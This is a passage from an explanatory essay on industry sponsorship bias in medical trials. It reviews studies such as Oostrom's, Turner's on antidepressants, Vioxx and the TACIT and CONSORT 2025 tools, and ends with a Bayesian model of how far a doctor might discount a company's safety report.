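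If so, making companies announce their trials in advance should help. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Among preregistered trials, the effect was roughly zero.

These figures are encouraging, but preregistration may not fully explain them. A 2007 American law also required companies to report results, and attitudes to transparency were changing at the same time. Only 12% of the groups of patients in Oostrom's data came from preregistered trials, and the comparison between those and the rest was only weakly significant. Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the results, as the 23% figure shows. And regulators approved many drugs that doctors still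 prescribe, including Prozac, long before 2005.

### Comparing trials within a meta-analysis

Oostrom's method works only where several funders have tested the same drugs. Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard, Andreas Lundh, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and their colleagues instead use meta-analyses, which combine the results of similar trials, usually of one treatment for one condition. They compare the company-funded trials with the others within each meta-analysis, then average the differences over hundreds of meta-analyses. This method covers many more treatments, but the trials match less closely than Oostrom's do.

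*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight earlier studies covering 2,725 trials. It reports the difference between company-funded trials and other trials as a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome, and a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that treatments seemed to reduce those odds more in the company-funded trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the result doesn't rule out that funding made no difference.

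Nejstgaard and colleagues decided in advance to split the studies into two groups. Studies that assessed only whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which if anything means smaller effects in company trials. Studies that assessed whether the funder might have influenced the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). This suggests that a company's influence over a trial matters more than its funding. The researchers say the finding needs confirming because it differs from earlier research.

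Companies often do more than pay for trials. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most cited trials published after 2018. Industry had funded 68% of them, 59% had authors from industry, and in 47% industry staff took part in the analysis. The results typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers say that this doesn't prove bias. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to state in a trial's protocol what role the sponsor and funders have in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. This may make it easier for readers to tell whether a company only paid for a trial or also controlled it.

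The same group is now running a larger study called COMFIT. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, describes the data, which come from 17 earlier studies, seven of which had never published an analysis of funding. Including those seven is sensible because research on bias can itself suffer from publication bias if people who find no link with funding don't publish. The group had 4,936 trials after removing overlaps and meta-analyses in which every trial had the same kind of funding. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). This ratio isn't from the main analysis; it comes from the largest of the 17 studies, which supplied about a fifth of the data.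 Another difficulty is that 35% of the trials didn't report who had funded them.

Part of the apparent gap between a ratio of 0.90 and Oostrom's "half as much again" comes from the different units. Suppose that 30% of patients on a placebo have a bad outcome and that independent trials of a drug give an odds ratio of 0.70. Then about 23% of patients on the drug have the bad outcome, or 7 fewer in every 100. If the company's trials exaggerate by a ratio of 0.90, their odds ratio is 0.63, and about 21% of patients on the drug have the bad outcome, or nearly 9 fewer in every 100. The company's trials would therefore show a benefit about a quarter larger, which is not far from the third that Oostrom gets when she weights her trials by size. The proportion would be lower for a more effective drug.

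Cochrane's figures are different again because they count how many trials favoured the product, and a small shift in results can make many more trials statistically significant. The remaining difference may well be real. Psychiatric rating scales leave room for bias, and many of Oostrom's trials predate preregistration. She also recorded which company sold each drug. A study that only labels trials "commercial" may miss bias when rival companies each fund trials that favour their own drug, because the biases cancel out.

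### Studies of single fields

Many researchers have studied one treatment or specialty at a time, with mixed results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies in various kinds of surgery. Five found a significant link between industry funding and positive results, and six did not. Two other studies, both from 2026, also found no significant link, but their figures are less reassuring than that finding suggests.

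Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined 430 trials of pain relief after the removal of wisdom teeth. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 178 trials in hand surgery, only 32 of which had industry funding. The ratios and intervals in this table follow from the counts they published:

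| Study and outcome | Industry trials | Unsponsored or unfunded trials | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufato and colleagues: significant result for pain | 111 of 127 (87%) | 76 of 98 (78%) | 1.13 (0.99 to 1.28) |
| Guimarães and colleagues: favourable main outcome | 15 of 32 (47%) | 38 of 102 (37%) | 1.26 (0.80 to 1.97) |
| Guimarães and colleagues: favourable conclusion | 21 of 32 (66%) | 50 of 102 (49%) | 1.34 (0.97 to 1.84) |

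The hand surgery ratios are almost the same as Cochrane's 1.27 and 1.34. With only 32 industry trials, the match is partly luck. The study was too small to confirm Cochrane's result, but it isn't evidence against it.

Rufato and colleagues overstate their findings when they write of "the absence of sponsorship bias" in wisdom-tooth trials. Their test, which gave a *p*-value of 0.241, compared four groups at once, including 182 trials with no funding information. Comparing only the sponsored and unsponsored trials gives a *p*-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. But that doesn't establish bias either, because 88% of the sponsored trials included a comparison with a placebo, against 58% of the unsponsored ones, and the sponsored trials had a median of 199 patients, against 60. Both differences make a significant result more likely, regardless of who funds the trial.

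Other studies have found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 for cardiovascular trials, but industry had funded 88% of them, which left few others for comparison. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits when they had no industry funding. Only three of the 49 studies had purely industry funding, so the result is shaky, but it makes sense. A company deciding whether to pay for trials in people loses money if its animal studies overstate a drug's benefits, whereas an academic may gain from a striking result because it is easier to publish.

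A review of 500 studies of meat and health, which Nestle (2026) describes in *Meat industry* on her food politics blog, found a far bigger gap than Cochrane did. The 78 studies with industry involvement had 16.4 times the odds of a conclusion favourable to eating meat. Their likelihood of reaching one was less than 16.4 times as high, although the summary Nestle quotes treats the two measures as the same. If 20% of the other studies were favourable, for instance, about 80% of the industry studies would be, or four times the share. Some of the gap could be confounding, since the meat industry can choose which questions about meat it funds.

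Funding very likely affects published claims about efficacy. The pattern appears across many fields, and in psychiatry it remains when the drugs are identical. The research doesn't show that companies often falsify data, and the doctor can't use it to determine how biased a particular article is. If company trials exaggerate benefits by a quarter on average, every trial could overstate them a little, or most could be accurate and a few badly wrong.

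### From efficacy to safety

Nearly all the good evidence on industry funding is about whether treatments work, so applying it to safety claims is an inference. The sponsorship effect could be larger for safety, because a company has to find a difference between a pill and a placebo to show that the pill works, but only has to fail to find one to support a claim that it is safe. Small trials and patchy records make any difference harder to see, which hurts a company trying to prove efficacy but helps one trying to reassure people about side effects. The effect could also be smaller for safety, because companies must report serious side effects to regulators and may face lawsuits if they hide them.

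Later research on how trials report harms doesn't settle the matter. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 45 articles on hay fever and similar allergies, about three quarters of them from industry-sponsored trials, with the same trials' entries in the US government's registry. Forty-three of the articles had at least one inconsistency about side effects, but some of these inconsistencies were unfavorable to the sponsor. Five articles differed from the registry on how many patients left the trial because of side effects, and four of those gave the higher number.

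Researchers without a product to sell also report harms badly. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a study that found journal articles under-reported mild side effects in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. It also cites a review that found 27% of 133 trial reports in general medical journals gave no information on severe side effects. So even a perfect comparison between company trials and independent ones would show only whether companies report harms worse than a fairly low standard.

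The closest thing to a safety measure in Oostrom's data is the dropout rate, which averaged 29%. Patients often stop taking a drug because of its side effects, but also because it isn't working. When she compared trials of the same pair of drugs, she found no significant difference in dropout between trials with and without the maker's involvement. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that companies made their drugs look easier to tolerate.

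It is still reasonable to expect some bias in safety claims, because the same people at the company usually report both benefits and harms and have the same reason to want good news about each. When a company leaves a disappointing trial unpublished, the trial's data on side effects usually stay out of the journals too. The doctor therefore has a fair idea which way the company's article is likely to err, but she can't apply the 1.27 or 0.90 from the efficacy research to the article's 31 and 29 serious side effects. She would do better to look the trial up in the registry, which had side-effect reports for all 99 of the registered allergy trials, while fewer than half of the 45 articles reported side effects completely.

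## Where bias enters a study and how to look for it

The doctor can judge the article in front of her by going through the trial in the order the company ran it and asking what the company could have gained from each choice. The James Lind Library's *Recognizing researcher/sponsor biases and fraud* explains that sponsors' interests bias studies mainly through ordinary faults in design, analysis and reporting. These faults don't require fraud, and a reader can find traces of many of them.

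### The question, the comparator and the dose

A company chooses what its trial tests. The blood pressure trial tested whether the pill caused more serious side effects than a placebo over one year. Even if done perfectly, it could not show whether the pill is safer than the cheap drugs doctors already prescribe, or what happens after five years.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that directly compared two newer antipsychotic drugs. They hid the drugs' names and doses and asked two doctors, who didn't know who had paid for the trials, to judge which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Different companies had tested the same two drugs and reached opposite conclusions.

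Two of the researchers then read the full reports to look for causes, and the choice of dose was one of the clearest. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day and that higher doses cause more movement problems without helping more. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 milligrams in trials it sponsored, while its competitors consistently used higher doses, up to 12 milligrams in some trials. An excessive dose of a rival's drug makes the sponsor's own drug look safer. Several trials also capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams although 20 worked best, and underdosing a rival's drug makes the sponsor's look more effective.

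This didn't require cheating, since trial designers often just followed the dose range on the rival drug's label. A reader can compare the doses with those in treatment guidelines and in the rival company's own trials. Heres and colleagues suggest that a company planning such a trial ask its competitor to propose the dose.

Some trials, called non-inferiority trials, aim to show only that one drug is not much worse than another. The result depends heavily on how much worse the company allows the drug to be. In some of the antipsychotic trials, a drug could pass with just over 60% of its rival's effect. If the maker of the blood pressure pill decided that up to 20 extra serious side effects per 1,000 patients counted as "not much worse", its trial would pass, because the confidence interval for the difference between 31 and 29 goes no higher than about 17. A later analysis led by the Stanford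 researcher John Ioannidis found that industry-funded trials use such designs more often than other trials do, and that the industry-funded trials with these designs nearly always favour the sponsor, according to a summary by EURETINA, a society of eye specialists.

Heres and colleagues admit that their explanations are speculative, because only repeating each trial without the suspected fault could show whether the fault mattered. The two researchers who looked for faults also knew who the sponsors were. A later review, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, pooled 78 studies using a common symptom scale, and accounting for sponsorship changed the results little. Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics was also small. These findings are compatible if much of the bias lay in which results the abstracts emphasised, rather than in the patients' symptom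 scores.

### Participants and outcomes

The choice of participants can make a drug look safer or more effective than it will be in ordinary use. If the blood pressure trial excluded people over 75 and people with kidney disease, it would record fewer serious side effects than doctors will see. Researchers may have a good reason to protect frail patients from an untested drug, so an exclusion isn't evidence of bad faith. But a reader should check whether the article's conclusion covers people the trial left out.

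A less obvious problem in the antipsychotic trials was that some volunteers had probably already tried risperidone without success, because doctors had prescribed it for more than five years before some of its rivals appeared. Including these patients would put risperidone at a disadvantage. Heres and colleagues found that the researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded them.

Next, the company decides what to measure. A trial might record blood pressure at several times, along with strokes, dizziness, hospital visits and many other outcomes. If a drug does nothing and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 64%. The researchers may then put that outcome at the top of the article because they sincerely think it was the interesting one all along.

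In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials, which are the plans researchers write before a trial starts, with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the articles had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. On average, half the efficacy outcomes and about two thirds of the harm outcomes in a trial were reported in too little detail for other researchers to use. When Chan's team asked the trial researchers about unreported outcomes, 86% of those who answered said there were none, although the documents showed otherwise.

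This study shows how much researchers can leave out without readers noticing, and that reading the protocol is a more reliable way to find omissions than asking the researchers afterwards. It doesn't show that companies were hiding harms. Some of the trials had no industry funding, and researchers were more likely to report a harm fully if the difference between the groups was statistically significant. A seller trying to hide side effects would usually do the opposite.

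### When to stop counting

A trial's early results go up and down by chance, so a company that can stop a trial whenever it likes can stop when the results look good. To prevent this, researchers are supposed to set the stopping rules in advance. But a company can also gain by counting some kinds of events for longer than others, as Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx shows.

In 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a Merck-funded trial of Vioxx in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. The article also reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. Five years later, the journal's editors published an expression of concern after learning of heart attacks in three more patients on Vioxx. The trial had stopped counting heart problems about a month before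 it stopped counting stomach problems, and the article didn't mention this. The authors replied that they had chosen the earlier date in advance. Even so, the trial measured the drug's benefit for a month longer than its harm.

Including the three missing heart attacks raised the ratio from about four to one to five to one, so the published figures already gave a careful reader reason to worry. The article's suggestion that naproxen might protect the heart, which would make Vioxx harmless, probably reassured people more than the omission did. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Readers could have raised this objection without knowing who paid for the trial. From early 2001, they could also have found the missing heart attacks in the full count on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website.

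Merck also supported a 2001 analysis combining several trials of Vioxx, which found no increased risk of blood clots in the arteries. Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche report in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* that a later analysis without industry support did find an increase, and that this increase was already apparent in publications available to the Merck-supported researchers. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

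### Analysis and publication

A statistician has to decide which patients to count. Suppose six people stop taking the blood pressure pill because they feel ill, and have heart attacks during the next month. If the company counts only events among people still taking the pill, it reports 31 serious side effects. If it counts everyone who started on the pill, it reports 37. Either method is defensible because a heart attack after someone stops taking the pill may have nothing to do with it, but a company that chooses after seeing both numbers will be tempted by the lower one. A reader can look for phrases such as "on-treatment analysis" and for patients who enrolled but are missing from the tables.

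Heres and colleagues found a similar case in an antipsychotic trial. The two drugs did not differ significantly when the researchers filled in missing scores with each patient's last recorded score. The researchers did find a difference when they used only the scores they had observed, and they presented that result in detail.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, had an unusually good way of checking both analysis and publication. To get approval for a drug in the United States, a company has to register its trials with the FDA in advance and send in the results, and the agency does its own analysis. Turner's team compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals:

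| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 48 of 51 trials (94%) had positive results. The FDA reviewed 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. The drugs' average effect was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

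Missing trials were the larger part of the problem, but the 11 trials in the fourth column show that published articles could mislead too. Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had held the missing trials back or journals had rejected them. All the trials came from companies, so the comparison can't show that universities would have done better. Still, it suggests how to find out what a company has left out, which takes a list that the company didn't compile, such as a regulator's files or a trial registry.

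### The wording of conclusions

Two groups can analyse similar data and give readers different advice. Jørgensen and colleagues compared pairs of reviews about the same drugs, one by Cochrane and one in an ordinary journal, written within two years of each other. Eight of the journal reviews had industry support. On average, their estimates of the treatment effects were similar to those in the matching Cochrane reviews. But all seven of them that reached a conclusion recommended the new drug without reservations, and none of the Cochrane reviews did.

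Some of the difference was about money. Seven of the eight Cochrane reviews noted that the new drug cost more, and none of the industry reviews treated this as a problem. Other differences concerned the evidence. Both reviews of amisulpride, an antipsychotic, found a pattern suggesting that unfavourable trials were missing. The Cochrane reviewers advised caution about the result. The industry reviewers dismissed the pattern because the manufacturer, which had a financial interest in the answer, said it had done no other studies.

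Eight pairs is a small sample, and Jørgensen and colleagues disclose that they worked at a Cochrane centre. They also published the details of each pair so readers could check their judgments. Their study suggests the simple precaution of reading the results and writing down one's own conclusion before reading the company's.

Abstracts need particular care because many doctors read nothing else. Heres and colleagues describe an antipsychotic abstract in which the authors reported a significant difference in side effects that favoured the sponsor's drug, but mentioned the unfavourable side effects without saying whether they were significant.

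### How honest people come to favour one side

A dishonest company would have obvious reasons to make these choices. Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues tested whether honest experts would show the same bias.

American courts use psychologists to assess how dangerous sex offenders are, and experts for the prosecution tend to give higher scores than experts for the defence. This difference alone doesn't show that being hired changes experts' opinions, because lawyers look for experts who already favour their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* similarly points out that patterns in real cases can't show why experts side with whoever hired them.

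Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, therefore assigned experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two standard instruments, and deceived some into thinking the prosecution had hired them and the rest into thinking the defence had. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

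The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert gave the same offender a higher score than about 80% of defence experts did. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist with items such as whether someone is "glib", than on the Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal record. According to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a post on the website of a group that campaigns against sex offender registries, the Static-99R scores differed significantly in only one of the four cases.

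The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias. Murrie thought most people in the field try to be objective, and that the biased ones were "less objective than they thought". A later study, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gives two explanations for unintentional bias. Being hired can make experts feel part of a team, and they may then notice evidence that fits their side's case and overlook the rest.

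The experiment can't separate the effect of money from the effect of team loyalty, because the experts thought one side was both paying them and relying on them. RSOL Wisconsin adds that the deception included hints of more work if the consultation went well. Since the researchers compared the two sides with each other, the gap between them doesn't show which side strayed further from the right score.

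The difference between the two instruments is the most useful finding for the blood pressure trial. Priya has worked for the company much longer than Murrie's experts worked for their pretend clients, so her loyalty as well as her shares could sway her close calls. They could hardly affect whether she records a patient as dead, but they might affect whether she blames the pill for the death. So the doctor should look first at the results that needed the most judgment.

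### TACIT and CONSORT 2025

Most checklists for assessing medical research say little about conflicts of interest. In *Systematic review finds that appraisal tools for medical research studies address conflicts of interest superficially*, Lundh, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019) found 27 checklists that mentioned the subject, each with only one or two short items on it. Only five had an item on whether a conflict might have influenced the study. The rest covered only whether the authors had disclosed their interests or whether a conflict existed.

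Some of the same researchers then developed TACIT, the tool for reviewers of medical trials that Hróbjartsson has presented to Cochrane. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, describe a group of 20 experts, four preliminary studies and a final consensus meeting in May 2025. In one of the studies, experienced trial researchers said that conflicts can distort trials in various ways but that good management can reduce the influence. A draft that Hróbjartsson presented in 2020 has four steps:

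1. Identify the funders, sponsors and any of their employees who have conflicts of interest, and what each did in the trial.
2. Do the same for the main academic researchers.
3. For each stage of the trial, judge whether anyone with an important conflict had an important role. If so, record "notable concern" about that stage.
4. Judge the level of concern about the trial as a whole.

The second step matters because academics can have financial ties of their own. Hróbjartsson cites a study of 195 drug trials in which the odds of a positive result were about 3.6 times as high when a lead researcher had financial ties to the drug's maker.

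The draft divides a trial into design, conduct, and analysis and reporting. The company that makes the blood pressure pill would get "notable concern" for all three, because its staff had an important role in each. For design, a reviewer would ask whether the results apply to ordinary patients. For conduct, the reviewer would ask how the staff enrolled patients and recorded side effects, and for analysis and reporting, whether they had reported only selected results.

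A trial rated "notable concern" isn't necessarily biased. A reviewer combining 20 trials can repeat the calculation without the trials that raised concern, or compare them with the rest, to see whether the answer changes. Lundh and colleagues also added a judgment about whether there was enough information to assess the conflicts. Without it, a trial whose authors say nothing about funding would look cleaner than one whose authors disclose everything.

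TACIT's main weakness is that it will probably flag most company trials, since companies so often take part in the work. Hróbjartsson's presentation lists how to handle the degree of a conflict as an unsolved problem. A doctor with only one article can use TACIT to decide where to look, but not to tell a good company trial from a bad one. The tool is also new. Hróbjartsson and his colleagues offered reviewers an unpublished version and planned to submit a paper on it in early 2026. Cochrane's *How to address conflicts of interests in systematic reviews using TACIT* (2026) provides a recorded training session from that February.

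TACIT works only if authors report who did what. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls for this in item 5a of its checklist, which covers the sources of funding and other support, such as free drugs, and the funders' role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. Item 5b covers the authors' own conflicts of interest. "The company funded this study" therefore doesn't satisfy item 5a. To satisfy it, authors could write, for example, that company staff chose the dose and kept the database while a university statistician did the analysis.

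Other items help a reader look for the faults described above:

| Stage | What CONSORT 2025 asks authors to report | What a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator and dose | Enough detail for others to repeat the treatments (item 13) | A dose outside the usual range |
| Outcomes | The outcomes chosen in advance (14) and important later changes (10) | A main outcome that is missing from the protocol |
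| Side effects | How the researchers defined and looked for harms (15) | Staff who waited for patients to complain |
| Stopping point | Dates of follow-up for both benefits and harms (23a), and why the trial ended (23b) | Different dates for benefits and harms |
| Analysis | Who is in each analysis (21b) | Patients who enrolled and then disappeared |
| Conclusions | An interpretation that fits the results and balances benefits and harms (29) | Praise in the abstract that the tables don't support |

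If the Vioxx article had followed item 23a, readers would have seen the two closing dates. But CONSORT is a guide to complete reporting, and it warns against using the checklist to score a trial's quality. A company could describe an unfair dose in full detail. And since the checklist covers one trial at a time, following it can't reveal that the company has left another trial unpublished.

### Whether the funder matters after the checks

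Some scientists think all this checking makes the funder's name unnecessary. In *Conflict of Interest: The New McCarthyism in Science* (1993), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that readers should judge research on its merits, and that requiring authors to disclose their funding encourages people to prejudge it. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, took a similar position in his 2012 editorial *Believe the Data*, a response to a study in which doctors trusted hypothetical trials less if a drug company had paid for them. According to NEJM Clinician, Drazen criticized this tendency. He pointed out that researchers with government grants also have something to gain, such as promotion and recognition, from results that change medical practice.

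The strongest argument for this view is that two trials with the same design, conduct and complete data support the same conclusions, whoever paid for them. A reader who has already allowed for every fault in a trial and then marks it down because of its funder counts those faults twice.

The Vioxx article is a difficult case for Drazen, who signed the expression of concern about it. In 2000, his journal's reviewers and editors checked the article in the usual way and missed the three heart attacks and the early closing date. A reader who had trusted the article a little less because Merck paid for the trial would have been closer to the truth. But everyone already knew that Merck had paid. A company memo that lawyers obtained for a lawsuit finally exposed the problem, so the case also supports Rothman's view that data settle these questions better than motives do.

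The Cochrane reviewers found more general evidence against Rothman and Drazen. Company trials favoured the sponsor's product more often despite passing the standard quality checks, so the reviewers concluded in 2017 that there was an industry bias that those checks could not explain. One possible reason lies in the rules for the checks. Under Cochrane's 2011 handbook, which Hróbjartsson quotes, reviewers were not supposed to count a very low dose of the comparison drug as a risk of bias, because it doesn't affect whether the trial correctly measured the difference between the two treatments as given. By that rule, some of the unfair doses that Heres and colleagues criticised would not have affected a trial's score.

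In 2013 two Cochrane researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should record funding as a standard source of bias. Lisa Bero argued that they should, since funding can affect the comparator, the coding of outcomes, the analysis and the decision to publish. Jonathan Sterne replied that the remedy was to report conflicts of interest, detect missing results better, and use statistical methods that compare many treatments at once. The James Lind Library's description supports Sterne's view in principle, because a bias that works through design, analysis and reporting should disappear once reviewers can measure all three. They can't yet do that in practice, so the funder's name is still useful information. But Bero's proposal would treat a well-run company trial and a badly run one alike on that item. According to Lundh and colleagues, the newer Cochrane handbook tells reviewers to consider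 conflicts of interest when they assess a trial, without treating them as a separate type of bias.

David Resnik and Kevin Elliott, in *Taking Financial Relationships into Account When Assessing Research* (2013), agree with Rothman that readers should evaluate a study on its scientific merits, but add that the effects of money are often hard to detect that way. They suggest considering, among other things, how strong the financial incentives are, how easily someone could steer this kind of research without others noticing, and what safeguards were in place. By these criteria, the blood pressure company's interest should count heavily against Priya's judgments about close calls, and hardly at all against a count of deaths that a public registry confirms. These criteria are more useful than a rule that funding always matters or never does, but they don't determine how much to discount a finding.

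In *What Is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?* (2020), the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger argues that such research is flawed because the researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. In the 11 antidepressant trials that appeared in journals as successes, for example, the patients' scores may all have been correct, but they did not support the drug as strongly as the authors claimed.

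On Reutlinger's account, money may cause the fault but isn't part of it, so a university researcher who overstates a result out of vanity makes the same mistake. Rothman could accept this account, which implies that a reader who knew how strongly the data supported the conclusion wouldn't also need to know who funded the study. But she can know that only if she has the relevant data, and 22 of the antidepressant trials weren't in the journals. Rothman and Drazen are right about a reader who has checked everything, but almost nobody who reads a journal article has.

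### Checks that would make the interest irrelevant

For the blood pressure pill, the company's interest would stop mattering if people outside the company had done all of the following:

- compared the article with a protocol and analysis plan that the company had filed before the trial began
- obtained a complete list of the company's trials of the pill from regulators and registries, with the results of each
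- recalculated the 31 and 29 from the individual patients' data, including people who stopped taking the pill
- reclassified the side effects from the original medical records without knowing who had taken the pill
- confirmed that the dose, the patients and the length of the trial suit the decision that the doctor has to make

Each check removes only part of the reason for doubt. If outsiders have recalculated the figures but nobody has looked for other trials, the company's interest is no longer a reason to doubt the arithmetic, but it is still a reason to doubt that this was the company's only trial. CONSORT 2025 helps with some of these checks by asking authors to say where others can get the protocol, the analysis plan, the patient data and the statistical code.

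It is hardest to check afterwards whether the trial doctors looked for side effects properly. If they never asked about chest pain, patients who had it may not have mentioned it, and the records would contain nothing for an outsider to reclassify. Inspectors who visited the hospitals during the trial could have noticed that the doctors weren't asking. Otherwise the best check is a second trial in which investigators with no stake in the pill ask every patient about chest pain at every visit.

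## Calculating how far to lower confidence

Few readers can complete every check that would make a company's interest irrelevant, so they still have to decide how much weight to give its report. Walton's questions about bias don't provide that weight. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional methods of evaluating arguments leave out the source's reliability, and they use probability theory to include it. A basic version needs only simple arithmetic. Its inputs are mostly guesses, but working through the calculation shows which ones matter.

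### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Suppose the company has now run a larger trial of its blood pressure pill, and the doctor's prior, the probability she gives to the pill being safe before she considers the new report, is 0.70 because most older drugs of this type turned out to be safe. For simplicity, the pill is either safe, meaning it causes no extra serious side effects, or unsafe, meaning it causes 10 extra ones in every 1,000 patients.

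The pill passes the trial if the company's researchers find no significant excess of serious side effects. The probability of passing is *t* = 0.95 for a safe pill and *f* = 0.10 for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For an honestly reported pass, it is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

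*new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The odds that a pill that passes is safe are 7/3 × 9.5, or about 22 to 1, which is a probability of 0.96. Counting pills gives the same answer. Of 1,000 pills like this one, 700 are safe and 665 of those pass, while 300 are unsafe and 30 of those pass. So 665 of the 695 pills that pass are safe, or 96%.

### Adding the company's interest

Now let *b* be the probability that the company reports "safe" whatever the truth. It might do so by lying, by settling every close call in its own favour, or by burying a bad result. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *b*, it reports the trial honestly. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" report becomes:

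*[b + (1 − b)t] / [b + (1 − b)f]*

If *b* is 0.3, a safe pill gets a good report with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965 and an unsafe pill with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37, so the ratio falls from 9.5 to 2.6. It falls mainly because bias raises an unsafe pill's chance of a good report from 10% to 37%, while a safe pill's chance was already 95% and barely changes.

| *b* | Likelihood ratio of a "safe" report | Doctor's confidence, starting from 0.70 |
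|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

A small bias greatly weakens the report as evidence, because even a one-in-ten chance of an automatic "safe" almost halves the ratio. But the doctor's confidence never falls below her prior of 0.70, because at worst the report is worthless and she should set it aside.

It takes much stronger evidence of cheating to believe the opposite of a maker's report than to trust the report less. Suppose that makers of safe pills always report honestly and only makers of unsafe pills cheat. A "safe" report would be evidence against the pill's safety only if makers of unsafe pills reported "safe" regardless of their results in more than 94% of cases. A profit motive alone is far from enough to show that cheating is that common.

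*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same algebra to research in general. Its bias term, *u*, is the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings. Ioannidis expects financial interests to increase *u*. If a treatment has an even chance of working, and a well-run trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, his formula makes a positive result about 94% likely to be true with no bias and about 85% likely with *u* at 0.10.

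This algebra implies that better testing can't make up for bias. Even if the trial passed every safe pill and failed every unsafe one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/*b*. With *b* at 0.3, that is 3.3, which would raise the doctor's confidence to 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary trial. Ioannidis (2007) derives the equivalent limit in a reply to critics of his article. Two of those critics, Goodman and Greenland (2007), had complained that his model "severely diminishes the evidential value of studies", so that even meta-analyses can't provide more than modest evidence.

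Their complaint also applies to the pill model if the doctor uses the same *b* for everything the company publishes. She should use a lower *b*, as well as a lower *f*, for a large trial whose outcomes leave no room for judgment, because a company can't shift a count of deaths among 14,000 patients as easily as Priya could shift four close calls.

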